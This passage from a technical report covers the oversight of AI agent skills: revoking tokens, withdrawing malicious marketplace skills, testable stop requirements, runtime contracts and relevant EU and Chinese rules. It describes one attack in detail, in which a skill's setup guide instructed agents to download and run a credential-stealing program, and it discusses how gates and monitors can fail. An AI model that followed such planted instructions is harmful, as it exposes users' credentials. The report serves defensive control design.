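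The paper reports only a simulated demotion, in which a published agent with the Nova Pro score would have become deprecated, with 30 days until retirement. The abstract describes the complete lifecycle, but the paper reports no agent that actually retired. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence that the system can move users to a replacement, remove copies or cut off an agent that still has a working credential.

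Five prompts are also too few for a decision about retirement. If each answer is either right or wrong, an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time will answer all five correctly in about a third of tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). One Nova Pro agent passed with a correctness score of 0.80, although the stated threshold was 0.90. Either the program did not apply the rule as written or the published account omits a step.

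Kang and Wang also describe deprecated agents inconsistently. Their definitions keep these agents visible with a warning, but their results exclude them from search. If search excludes them, an agent that searches the registry for every task would lose access to them on the first day of the grace period. Either way, an agent that has saved a deprecated agent's address can keep calling it, because hiding an entry does not make the service refuse requests.

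### An emergency withdrawal

If the company learns that a script in the payment package has been sending passwords to an unknown server, it can't give thirty days' notice, so the order of the withdrawal steps changes.

| | Planned withdrawal | Emergency withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find dependent agents | Block calls to the skill and loading of the package |
| 2 | Block new adoption | Revoke the skill's credentials |
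| 3 | Announce a date | End sessions and scripts that use the skill |
| 4 | Let current work finish | Preserve logs and a copy of the package |
| 5 | Revoke credentials | Find and warn the owners of dependent agents |
| 6 | Remove installed and cached copies | Remove copies and anything the skill left behind |
| 7 | Return or delete data | Replace every password and key the skill could read |
| 8 | Preserve records | Settle what happens to data held by the provider |
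| 9 | Reserve the old name | Reserve the old name |

For emergencies, AWS recommends an automated switch that immediately revokes an agent's permissions and halts its operations. The organisation using the switch would run the dependency analysis afterwards and accept that some agents will fail. If the registry was out of date before the emergency, finding those agents will take much longer.

The company should preserve evidence before it deletes anything, since an employee who erases the skill's folder may destroy the only record of what the script did. Staff should change passwords from a clean machine, because malware still running on the affected machine could read the new passwords.

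Stopping a skill abruptly is a reasonable default for supplier payments, where the usual result is that an invoice is paid late. It could be a bad choice for a skill that controls the cooling in a food warehouse. The owner of that skill should decide in advance what has to take over the cooling before the switch cuts the skill off.

### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Revocation may not take effect immediately. Remote MCP servers that require authorisation generally use OAuth, a family of standards under which an issuer gives the agent an access token to send with each call. Many tokens are self-contained, with an expiry time and a signature that the service can check without contacting the issuer. Such a token can therefore keep working after the issuer revokes it, until it expires.

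RFC 7009, the OAuth specification for token revocation, requires issuers that implement it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends support for revoking access tokens. Refresh tokens are the longer-lived credentials that an agent exchanges for new access tokens. If the company forgets to revoke the refresh token, the agent can keep obtaining new access tokens and the withdrawal may never take effect.

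There are several ways to shorten the delay.

| Method | Longest delay after revocation | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short token lifetime | The remaining life of the newest token | More frequent renewals | Agents stop working if the issuer is unavailable for longer than a token lasts |
| Status check | Almost none, or the cache period if the gateway stores answers | A request to the issuer for each answer not in the cache | If the issuer is unavailable, the gateway has to refuse calls or accept unchecked tokens |
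| Pushed revocation event | Usually seconds | Both sides have to support the events | If a message is lost, the token may work until it expires |

Cutting the token lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 means twelve times as many renewals. The average delay for a single token is half its lifetime, but with a group of agents the company has to wait for the last token to expire. If nine agents hold 60-minute tokens of random ages, that takes 54 minutes on average.

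RFC 7662 defines the status check, in which the service sends the token to the issuer to check whether it is still active. Services may cache the response, but not beyond the token's expiry time if the response includes one. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines messages for pushed events, such as a revoked session or a changed credential. The recipient still has to match the message to the right tokens and refuse them.

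The purchasing company makes only about a thousand payment calls a month, so it can easily run a status check for every one, with no cache. Pushed events might work better for a service that handles thousands of calls a second, with short token lifetimes in case a message goes missing.

Suppose the company revokes all access and refresh tokens at noon. Its tokens last 60 minutes, its gateway caches status answers for 15 minutes, and one laptop with the payment package has just gone offline for two days. Full withdrawal takes as long as the longest delay among the routes that can still cause an effect.

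| Route | What ends it | Latest new payment |
|---|---|---|
| Calls through the gateway | The cached answer expires | 12:15 |
| Direct calls to the provider, which checks only signature and expiry | The newest token expires | 13:00 |
| Laptop that needs a valid token | Its token expires while it is offline | None |
| Laptop with a separate, permanent provider key | Someone revokes the key or deletes the copy | Two days later, or longer |

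Without the permanent key, full withdrawal takes 60 minutes, the longer of the 15-minute and 60-minute delays. The delays do not add together because the routes run in parallel and the gateway does not cache an answer beyond the token's expiry. If the provider accepted calls only from the gateway, full withdrawal would take 15 minutes.

The copy of the payment skill on the laptop can't make payments when the laptop reconnects, because its access token has long expired and its revoked refresh token can't get another. The company should still delete the copy, but it can declare the skill withdrawn without waiting for the laptop. If the copy can act without a valid token, for example by using a permanent key saved in a configuration file, the company must first revoke that key at the provider, which takes minutes and doesn't require finding the laptop.

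A script that deletes local files needs neither a token nor a network connection, so it could do harm on the offline laptop throughout the two days. The provider may also hold scheduled supplier payments. One accepted on Monday for Friday could go out long after every token has expired, so the company has to cancel these payments separately.

### Marketplace removals and installed copies

Deleting a skill's marketplace listing prevents new downloads but doesn't remove copies already installed. Those files are on the user's machine, and the runtime normally loads them without contacting the marketplace. Revoking tokens issued by the company often doesn't stop a malicious skill either, because it runs with the user's own permissions and doesn't need a token.

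Reports from 2026 describe several removals, but it is easy to confuse the number of skills found with the number removed. In February, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). Of these, 335 used fake installation requirements to deliver a program that steals data from Macs. In a separate investigation, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found that a single account had published more than 300 infected skills, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. ClawHub responded by scanning submissions, blocking downloads of malicious skills and rescanning active ones daily, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

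| Case | Skills identified | Marketplace's action | Help for people who had installed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, February 2026 | 341 | Removed them or marked them malicious; no separate total for removals | Scans and download blocks do not reach installed copies |
| ClawHub, February to May 2026 | 5 | Deleted all five and banned the accounts | Deletion from the marketplace does not reach installed copies |
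| skills.sh, August 2026 | 6 in the Paperclip family, plus a Browser Use skill; no total for removals | Removed the reported skills within 12 hours | Researchers published instructions for checking machines and replacing credentials |

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the five skills in the second case. One of them was still available in mid-May, although the software company JFrog had publicly disclosed it in March. The skill's author had padded a file with 22 megabytes of filler, which exceeded the size limits of many scanners.

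The third case involved imitations of skills for Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the Paperclip imitations were harmless copies when they appeared on 5 July on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a credential-stealing program. Zenity contacted Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, about three weeks later, at the start of August, and they then removed the reported skills and repositories. By contrast, researchers spotted each of the attacker's two packages on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, within two hours of publication.

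The listings showed more than 1.7 million installations, but this is not the number of victims. Zenity Labs says the figure is a total across related skills, not a count of unique users. Someone who installed a skill before 11 July and never updated it may have only the harmless version.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* says that people who installed the skills have to remove them manually. Deleting them may not be enough. Unit 42 found that some early ClawHub skills created scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attackers after the skills were deleted. Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its machine as compromised if the malware ran, and replacing credentials if the user cannot be sure it didn't.

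Even a safe replacement may not reach every installed copy. ClawHub's moderators can revoke one exact version and point "latest" to a safe one, according to Tessl's *clawhub moderation*. But OpenClaw documents that bulk updates skip pinned skills and that it refuses forced reinstallations of them too, so a user who pinned the malicious version keeps it until they unpin or remove it.

Removing a listing can also leave near-identical skills online. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake ClawHub tool that disappeared from the marketplace on 3 February, while a variant named "clawdhub1" remained available with nearly 100 installations. Banning the publisher and hiding all their skills affects more than one listing, but *skills registry threat models* warns that it can also remove legitimate work if the scanner was wrong or someone stole the publisher's account.

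To reach installed copies, a marketplace would need a way to mark a version as dangerous and make users' software refuse it. A log of downloads would help it find the people to warn. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells users not to install a hidden or revoked release, but gives no instructions for copies they already have.

A company can fill some of this gap itself by comparing its installed skills with the marketplace's listings every day. ClawHub's public interface can return a field showing whether ClawHub has blocked a skill as malware. If a listing has disappeared, the company should suspend its copy until someone finds out why, since the cause could be a harmless name change or a malicious release.

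## How can these controls be written as checkable requirements?

A policy requirement such as "the organisation can stop the skill" can't be tested, because it doesn't define what counts as stopping, who may do it or how quickly it has to work. In the purchasing agent's batch of 200 supplier payments, the stop reached the gateway with 75 payments unsent and 5 in progress. The gateway held back all 75, but two of the five settled after the stop, so one tester could report success and another failure.

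A testable version names an authorised person, a triggering event, a scope, a deadline, an observable result, the evidence to keep and an owner. The company might write (with invented figures, like all those for its agent):

> When the payments officer on call presses the stop button, the gateway has 5 seconds to start refusing every new payment call from every purchasing agent. The provider accepts no payment request from these agents more than 10 seconds after the press. The company keeps the stop command, the gateway's refusals and the provider's list of accepted requests for seven years. The head of accounts payable owns this control.

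The stop in the example would pass, because it took 3 seconds to reach the gateway and the provider had already accepted the five payments in progress. Timing starts when someone presses the button, so the 27 seconds spent noticing the fault and deciding to act don't count. Limiting that time needs a separate requirement, and so does recovering overpayments. The owner has to make sure the button still works after someone replaces the gateway, which is a different job from pressing it.

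### One requirement for each control

The same elements work for measurement, change and termination.

| Element | Every external payment has exactly one usage record | No payment runs on an unapproved version | No payment starts more than 60 minutes after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised person | Accounts staff may correct a record, but not delete it | A reviewer who did not write the change approves versions | The security or payments officer on call revokes credentials |
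| Triggering event | A debit from the agent's bank account | A payment call arrives at the gateway | An officer revokes a credential |
| Scope | All debits, including any that bypassed the gateway | All purchasing agents and open sessions | All tokens issued under that credential, on every route |
| Deadline | 10:00 on the next working day | Before the call leaves the gateway | 60 minutes |
| Observable result | One record with the same request identifier, supplier and amount | The session's package digest is on the approved list, or the gateway refuses the call | The provider accepts no later request under that credential |
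| Evidence | Bank statement and usage records | Call records with digests; dated list of approvals | Time of revocation; provider's list of accepted requests |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Owner of the payment skill | Head of security |

"Exactly one" means at least one record, so that no payment goes unmeasured, and at most one, so that nobody counts a payment twice. The company has to specify which store holds these records. Otherwise, a payment that both the gateway and the provider recorded would break the rule even though nothing had gone wrong. Retries belong under the payment's record as separate attempts.

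The second requirement must cover an agent that calls the payment tool without loading the package. That agent's session has no digest, so the gateway should refuse the call. The requirement leaves out the provider's code because the company cannot observe which version is running. A contract can oblige the provider to announce changes, but that is a separate requirement and needs different evidence.

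The third needs a definition of "starts". A scheduled payment that the provider accepted before the revocation complies if a payment starts at acceptance, but may violate the rule if it starts at the debit. The table uses acceptance, so scheduled payments need a separate rule. The company and the provider should also agree on a reference clock, because a two-minute difference between their systems could otherwise determine whether a payment complies.

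### The revocation deadline in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order and timing of events. In it, the third requirement becomes

G ( revoke(c) → G[>60 min] ¬start(c) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | "Always": what follows holds at every moment from here on |
| revoke(c) | An officer revokes credential c at this moment |
| → | "If … then" |
| G[>60 min] | At every moment more than 60 minutes later |
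| ¬ | "Not" |
| start(c) | The provider accepts a payment request made under credential c |

In words, after an officer revokes a credential, no payment under that credential may start more than 60 minutes later. The letter c, which identifies the credential, is essential because without it one revocation would forbid all company payments after those 60 minutes, even under a new credential.

The basic form of the logic has no minutes. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version for finite sequences with four operators: G, F ("eventually"), X ("next") and U ("until"). In their system, ContrAgent, each action by the agent is one position in the sequence, so X means the next action, whether it comes a second or a day later. A checker can still enforce the deadline if it reads the time separately. Let late(c) be true when more than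 60 minutes have passed since the revocation of c. The rule is then

G ( start(c) → ¬late(c) )

The gateway can check this version on each call, before the money moves, provided it knows when the revocation happened.

A requirement written with the operator F needs a deadline. Suppose the company wrote the first requirement as G(payment → F record), meaning that a record eventually follows every payment. A payment with no record yet wouldn't break this rule, because the record could still arrive. ContrAgent keeps such a rule in a state called ACTIVE and marks it as failed only if the session ends with the record still missing. If a purchasing agent's session stayed open for months, nobody could show a violation during that time. With the 10:00 deadline, a violation can be shown as soon as the deadline passes without a record.

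### The biconditional criterion

The requirement about usage records starts from the payments and looks for records. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a criterion that also starts from the records and looks for effects. It compares two collections:

D = the changes observed between the start and the end of a run

S = the irreversible actions that the audit log lists as approved and successfully executed

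The run passes if D and S contain the same operations on the same targets, each the same number of times, so two payments to one supplier need two log entries. "Biconditional" here means that an effect occurs if and only if the log contains a matching approved and executed action.

| Mismatch | Payment example | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An effect without a log entry | The bank shows a debit that the log does not contain | Something bypassed the gateway |
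| A log entry without an effect | The log lists a payment of 4,800 euros, but the bank shows no debit | Someone forged the entry, or the call failed silently |
| Both together | An employee approved a payment to supplier A, and supplier B received it | The payment went to the wrong target |

The test needs a source for D that is independent of the log. Metere describes D as "what the runtime says happened to the world". This wording is risky because a runtime that writes both collections can make them agree. If the company took both from its gateway's log, the 30 unexplained calls in its monthly reconciliation would be missing from both and the test would pass. If those calls were payments, the bank statement would show them. The purchasing agent should have its own bank account so that other departments' payments don't appear as unexplained effects. The comparison has to wait until the bank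 has booked the day's transactions.

The criterion compares operations and targets, but not amounts. A payment of 48,000 euros instead of 4,800 to the right supplier would pass, as Metere acknowledges. The company can catch such payment errors by also comparing the amount and the request identifier. Information theft is harder to catch, because an agent can leak supplier account numbers without changing the bank balance.

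Metere tested the criterion in 27,000 simulated runs with agents that tried to delete or alter files. A fifth of the runs were clean, and the rest each contained one of four deliberate faults: a bypass, a forged entry, a silent failure or a wrong target. The test program raised no false alarms and missed no faults. The criterion catches these faults by definition, so the result mainly shows that the program implements it correctly.

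In a second experiment, ten families of language models generated 4,816 adversarial requests, and a runtime with the criterion and other checks stopped 76.3 per cent of them. Metere says the remaining requests contained no real fault, since they were refusals, malformed output and the like, and reports that the runtime detected every request that did contain one. That explanation depends on how the experiment sorted the requests, and the runtime is Metere's own reference implementation, so an independent replication would be valuable.

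### Skillware's five-part bundle

Most of the payment package's rules are sentences in SKILL.md, mixed with advice to the model. Vladimiros Peilivanidis, in *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, proposes separating them. A skill in his Skillware format has five parts, each in its own file:

- a contract, with typed inputs and outputs, the publisher's identity and a list of rules
- an effect, the Python code that does the work
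- a directive, the instructions for the model
- an assurance file, which tests the code against the contract
- a presentation file for catalogues.

This would help with the payment skill, because code could reject a malformed account number before any request left the company. The formal definition requires the code to return a valid output and obey the contract's rules for every valid input. A test file cannot establish this because it tries only some inputs, and a payment field that accepts amounts up to 5,000 euros has 500,000 possible values, counted in cents. The rules are also free text, such as "Fail closed on malformed hex addresses", so a program can check them only after someone has turned them into code.

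For irreversible actions, a Skillware skill can require the parameter `confirmed: true`. In Peilivanidis's own benchmark, this kind of gate and a preview mode reduced unconfirmed actions on ambiguous requests from 54.6 to 3.2 per cent. The remaining 3.2 per cent matters for payments. The model fills in the parameter itself, so it can pass the gate by misreading a polite remark as consent. Requiring a recorded approval that the model cannot create would be a stronger control. The paper gives the benchmark's pass rate without Skillware as 58.2 per cent in one place and 81.5 per cent in another, so the totals also need clarification.

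*Skillware* (Fan and Lan, 2026) uses the same name differently, for a category of software that includes persistent agent skills and has its own identity and lifecycle. It does not prescribe the five-part bundle.

### Behavioural contracts at runtime

A behavioural contract states what must be true before, during and after an agent's work. The idea comes from conventional software, where a function may have a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. *Soteria* (2026) gives every tool a precondition and a postcondition, and adds rules about the whole sequence of calls. In one example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after retrieving it. The purchasing company could similarly require an earlier approval for the same invoice.

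A postcondition that checks only the payment would miss side effects. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) therefore uses frame clauses, which require everything outside a tool's advertised effect to stay the same. For example, paying an invoice must not change the supplier's bank details. The contract also shouldn't require a payment in every case. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract allows a class of outcomes that includes abstaining and escalating, so an agent that passes a doubtful invoice to an employee complies with it.

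Xiao and colleagues divide a contract into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption might be that the registry supplies valid approvals, and the guarantee might be that the agent uses only approved versions to make payments. ContrAgent blocks any call that permanently violates either one, and reports the two kinds of violation separately. This lets an investigator tell whether the agent or the registry failed, which is useful because they probably have different owners.

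Some contracts are statistical. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, where a single violation breaches the contract, from soft rules, which allow the agent to recover within a set number of steps. An agent satisfies the contract if it has at least probability p of keeping every hard rule throughout a session and at least probability p of recovering from soft violations. A value of p that sounds high may be too low for payments. The company's 940 monthly payments take about 78 sessions. If p is 0.99, sessions are independent and the agent only just meets the standard, the chance of at least one hard breach in a month is 1 − 0.99^78, or about 54 per cent.

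Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than expected. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both used the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which either failed. Suppose the company's two agents each fail on 2 per cent of payments. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.04 per cent. With a 90 per cent overlap, both would fail on about 1.9 per cent, so the second agent would catch almost none of the first agent's failures. The overlap may differ at other failure rates, but using a different model for the checking agent seems a sensible precaution, because doing so significantly reduced the association between the agents' failures in the experiment.

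The evidence behind these approaches is of different kinds.

| Work | Proved | Tested | Proposed or not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metere | A log that passes is free of the four listed faults (proof sketch) | Detection of those faults in simulated runs | Formal proof that a skill stays within its declared capabilities |
| *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* | Nothing about a real skill; the formula for assurance is a definition | 23 models on the author's own benchmark | Compliance for every possible input; use in robots and brain implants |
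| Xiao and colleagues | Live and later checks agree for rules that a finite record can refute, if the assumption holds (proof sketch) | Four benchmarks, with results competitive with those of model-based judges and other guardrails | Combining the contracts of several agents |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | A lower limit on joint reliability that does not assume independence | Shared failures in 18,000 missions | An added benefit from changing vendor once the model is already different |

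### A deny-by-default rule in Cedar

The gateway needs its rules in a form it can execute. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, is one option. The following rule adapts the refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* to the purchasing agent, with a shortened gateway name:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool___pay_supplier",
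  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payment-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "purchasing-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 5000
};
```

The rule lets one named caller use one tool on one gateway for amounts up to 5,000 euros. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, so if this is the only rule, the gateway refuses a payment of 5,001 euros, a payment by another agent and a call to any other tool. A `forbid` rule for amounts above 5,000 euros adds protection because it overrides every `permit`. It would still block those payments if a colleague later wrote a broader permission by mistake.

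Limits need to be written carefully. AWS describes its example as allowing refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for less than 500 and would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The error is in how the rule was written, not in the language. Testing the payment rule at 4,999, 5,000 and 5,001 euros would catch the same mistake.

Cedar examines each request on its own, so the rule above cannot use an employee's approval from ten minutes ago to allow a larger payment. AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, for rules that depend on earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that simultaneous calls can exceed a Dogwood spending limit if it adds up only completed transfers, but not if it adds up requests.

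An example rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has the same weakness. It is meant to make each approval valid for a single transfer, but it treats an approval as used only when a transfer has completed, so two transfers sent at the same moment could both rely on the same approval. For large payments, the company's gateway should mark an approval as used in the same indivisible step that releases the call.

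Dogwood's rules can also use only recent history. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule covers only the current session and at most the last 24 hours, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent that splits an invoice across two sessions would therefore avoid a cumulative limit. The automated analysis available for Cedar also doesn't work on rules with temporal conditions, as InfoQ notes, and rules about what must eventually happen are planned but not yet available.

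Neither language can enforce the meaning of the skill's instructions. For example, SKILL.md includes an instruction to match each invoice to a purchase order. The gateway receives the caller, the tool, the resource and the inputs, so a rule can require a purchase order number, but it can't establish that the model compared the two documents. An instruction such as "ask an employee if anything about the supplier seems unusual" has no corresponding field. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that turns plain English into rules and checks for conditions that are too broad or impossible to satisfy. It can translate only requirements that can be checked using the information the gateway receives. For other instructions, the company has to add a check outside the model, such as code that compares the invoice with the purchase order, or accept that compliance depends on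 the model's behaviour.

### When the registry is unreachable

The gateway checks the registry to see whether a version is still approved. If the registry doesn't respond, the gateway can either refuse the call (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). If the requirement doesn't specify which, the company will only find out what the gateway does when the registry is down.

Related systems tend to fail closed. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes a design that denies all tools when it cannot identify the caller. Metere recommends that a request for human approval count as denied if nobody answers in time. Both choices have a drawback, because refusing calls turns a fault in one registry into a fault in every skill that depends on it.

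Let q be the chance that the version has lost its approval without the gateway knowing, H the harm if the gateway then allows calls, and W the cost of waiting. Refusing is cheaper on average if

q × H > W

A two-hour outage during working hours would delay about 11 supplier payments. Most invoices can wait two hours, so W might be 20 euros of an employee's time. A compromised version could spend up to the daily limit of 50,000 euros before anyone noticed, so refusing is the better choice if q is above 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500. The company can't measure q that precisely, but assuming it is low is risky during an outage. Someone who has planted a malicious version would have a reason to take the registry offline, because failing open would switch off the check.

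The payment skill should therefore fail closed. The gateway can use a stored approval for up to 15 minutes, which covers short interruptions and still meets the 60-minute revocation deadline. It should not extend that period, even if the registry is still down. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse, and a stored approval carries the same risk. Employees can manually pay any invoices that fall due during a longer outage.

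Refusing is harder to justify for a read-only skill that searches public websites. If 40 employees lose their search tool for two hours, W might be 2,000 euros. If the likely harm from an outdated version is 5,000 euros, refusing is worthwhile only if q exceeds 40 per cent. The gateway should therefore keep allowing the last approved digest, perhaps for 24 hours, and record that it did so without a current answer. It should still refuse any version on the most recent blocklist it received.

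A read-only search skill can still cause harm, because a query can send confidential text to an outside server and a result can contain instructions meant to mislead the model. The company should therefore limit the exception to sessions without confidential documents, and it must keep the payment rules in force whatever the search returns. A search skill that reads customer records should fail closed, like the payment skill.

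## What do standards and laws require?

A company can choose its own deadline for stopping a payment skill, but outside rules may require it to keep records, suspend an agent or put a trained person in charge. Few of these rules mention skills. Most cover an AI system or agent as a whole, so the company has to work out how they apply to an instruction package or a remote tool. They range from binding EU regulations to drafts that anyone may submit.

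### When the EU AI Act applies to an agent

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the strongest legal requirements for stopping an agent, but the relevant articles cover only high-risk AI systems and do not apply yet.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover them, although the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition may miss agents' autonomous actions. This seems a small risk for the purchasing agent, because the definition includes systems that generate decisions that can influence virtual environments, and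 a payment request fits that description well.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains two ways an agent can be high-risk. The agent may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, workforce management and creditworthiness.

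Paying suppliers is not on the Annex III list, so the high-risk rules would not bind the purchasing company while its agent does only that, even if the agent moves millions of euros. An agent that ranks even ten job applicants probably would be high-risk. Office agents are also unlikely to count as safety components, because the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, exclude systems that serve only functions such as automation or convenience.

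An agent's intended purpose depends on what its provider writes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If these present the agent as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

A skill could also change an agent's purpose. Suppose the personnel department adds a CV-screening skill to the purchasing agent. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of a provider. Installing the skill might therefore give the company those obligations, even though nobody changed the agent's own software. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so its view of such cases could still change. In the meantime, whoever approves a new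 skill should check whether it introduces a use listed in Annex III.

Moving the CV screening to a remote tool would probably not take the system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Freshfields explains that the draft guidelines assess agentic systems as a whole and exempt only separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that human involvement does not take a system out of the category either. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

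The Digital Omnibus, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

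These dates are fixed, whether or not the supporting technical standards are ready. The core requirements have not changed, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. A system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have a separate regime. It is unclear whether replacing a skill would count as a significant design change, which matters for agents whose skills change every month.

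### Stopping and suspending a high-risk agent

The AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed for them, and markets it under their own name. The organisation that uses the system is the "deployer". The firm that runs a payment tool may be neither a provider nor a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible. The people responsible for oversight must be able to monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer to implement. The measures must be appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

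If Article 14 applied to a batch of payments, a safe state would presumably be a point where the batch could safely stop, such as just after an invoice is recorded in the ledger. The article sets no time limit and does not specify what should happen to requests that an outside service has already accepted. A company would have to add a time limit and a rule for those requests to make the requirement testable.

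The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

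The duty to suspend applies to the AI system, not to its individual skills. If the CV-screening package began rejecting applicants unfairly, blocking the package might remove the danger while the agent kept paying suppliers. Article 26 does not specify whether blocking the package would be enough. A cautious company would suspend the whole agent first and resume its other work once it could show that the package was the only cause.

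Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The logs on a remote tool's server will often be outside the deployer's control, so a deployer that wants access to them needs a contract.

Neither article requires a deployer to pin skills to a version. Article 25 comes closer, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of integrated tools, services and components. The agreement covers the information and technical access the provider needs, and could include notice of changes. Components that suppliers make publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and this exemption would cover many marketplace skills.

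*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes between the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the agent and the agent's deployer, each of which has its own obligations. An independent supplier of skills may be a fourth party, bound mainly by its contract.

### Switching providers under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives customers of data processing services the right to switch to another provider or to their own systems. The contract cannot require more than two months' notice, and the transition should normally take no longer than 30 days. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, after which the old provider must erase it. From 12 January 2027, providers cannot charge customers for switching.

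These rights would help a company withdraw some skills but not others, because they apply to data processing services, which give customers on-demand network access to shared, scalable computing resources. A hosted agent platform or a tool that runs code in the cloud could easily qualify. An instruction package stored on the company's own machines does not, because it is a set of files.

The payment tool is harder to classify because it runs as online software, which can be a data processing service, but the customer is buying a payment rather than computing capacity. A company should therefore put terms on data export, notice and deletion in the contract instead of relying on the Data Act. Even if the Act applied, it would not entitle the company to itemised usage records or an old version of the tool. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the switching rules for some customised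 services and smaller providers, so a company that relies on those rules should check the current text.

### China's standards for agents

China has written national guidance specifically for agents, the seven-part GB/Z 185-2026 series *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection*. The prefix GB/Z denotes guidance, and Lin and Zhang, writing for the Chinese news service ECNS, also call the parts "guiding" rules. Companies do not have to follow them unless a contract or another rule requires it.

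The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains a series of standards for AI agents. The first six parts cover architecture, identity codes, identity management, capability descriptions, discovery and interaction between agents. Part 7 specifies an architecture, processes and data formats for calling external tools. The ministry argues that protocols such as MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs.

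This system controls agents largely through their identities. A registration service checks an agent, gives it a unique code and issues its credentials, which the service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact, and permission checks continue through to the tool call.

If the purchasing company used such a service, it could suspend its agent on every platform that checks the agent's current status. This would also stop the agent's other work, which is excessive if only the payment skill is faulty. The ministry describes updates to agents' capability descriptions, but does not mention pinning a tool's version, metering calls or cancelling a call in progress. According to Lin and Zhang, agents received more than 2,000 identity codes at a promotion conference in Beijing, but that number does not measure how many tools check the codes.

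China is planning a mandatory national standard for AI agent security. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reports that the Standardization Administration issued a plan in July 2026 for *Basic security requirements for agent applications*, number 20263116-Q-252. The Cyberspace Administration oversees the work, and China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre lead the drafting. The plan authorises the project but creates no duties for companies.

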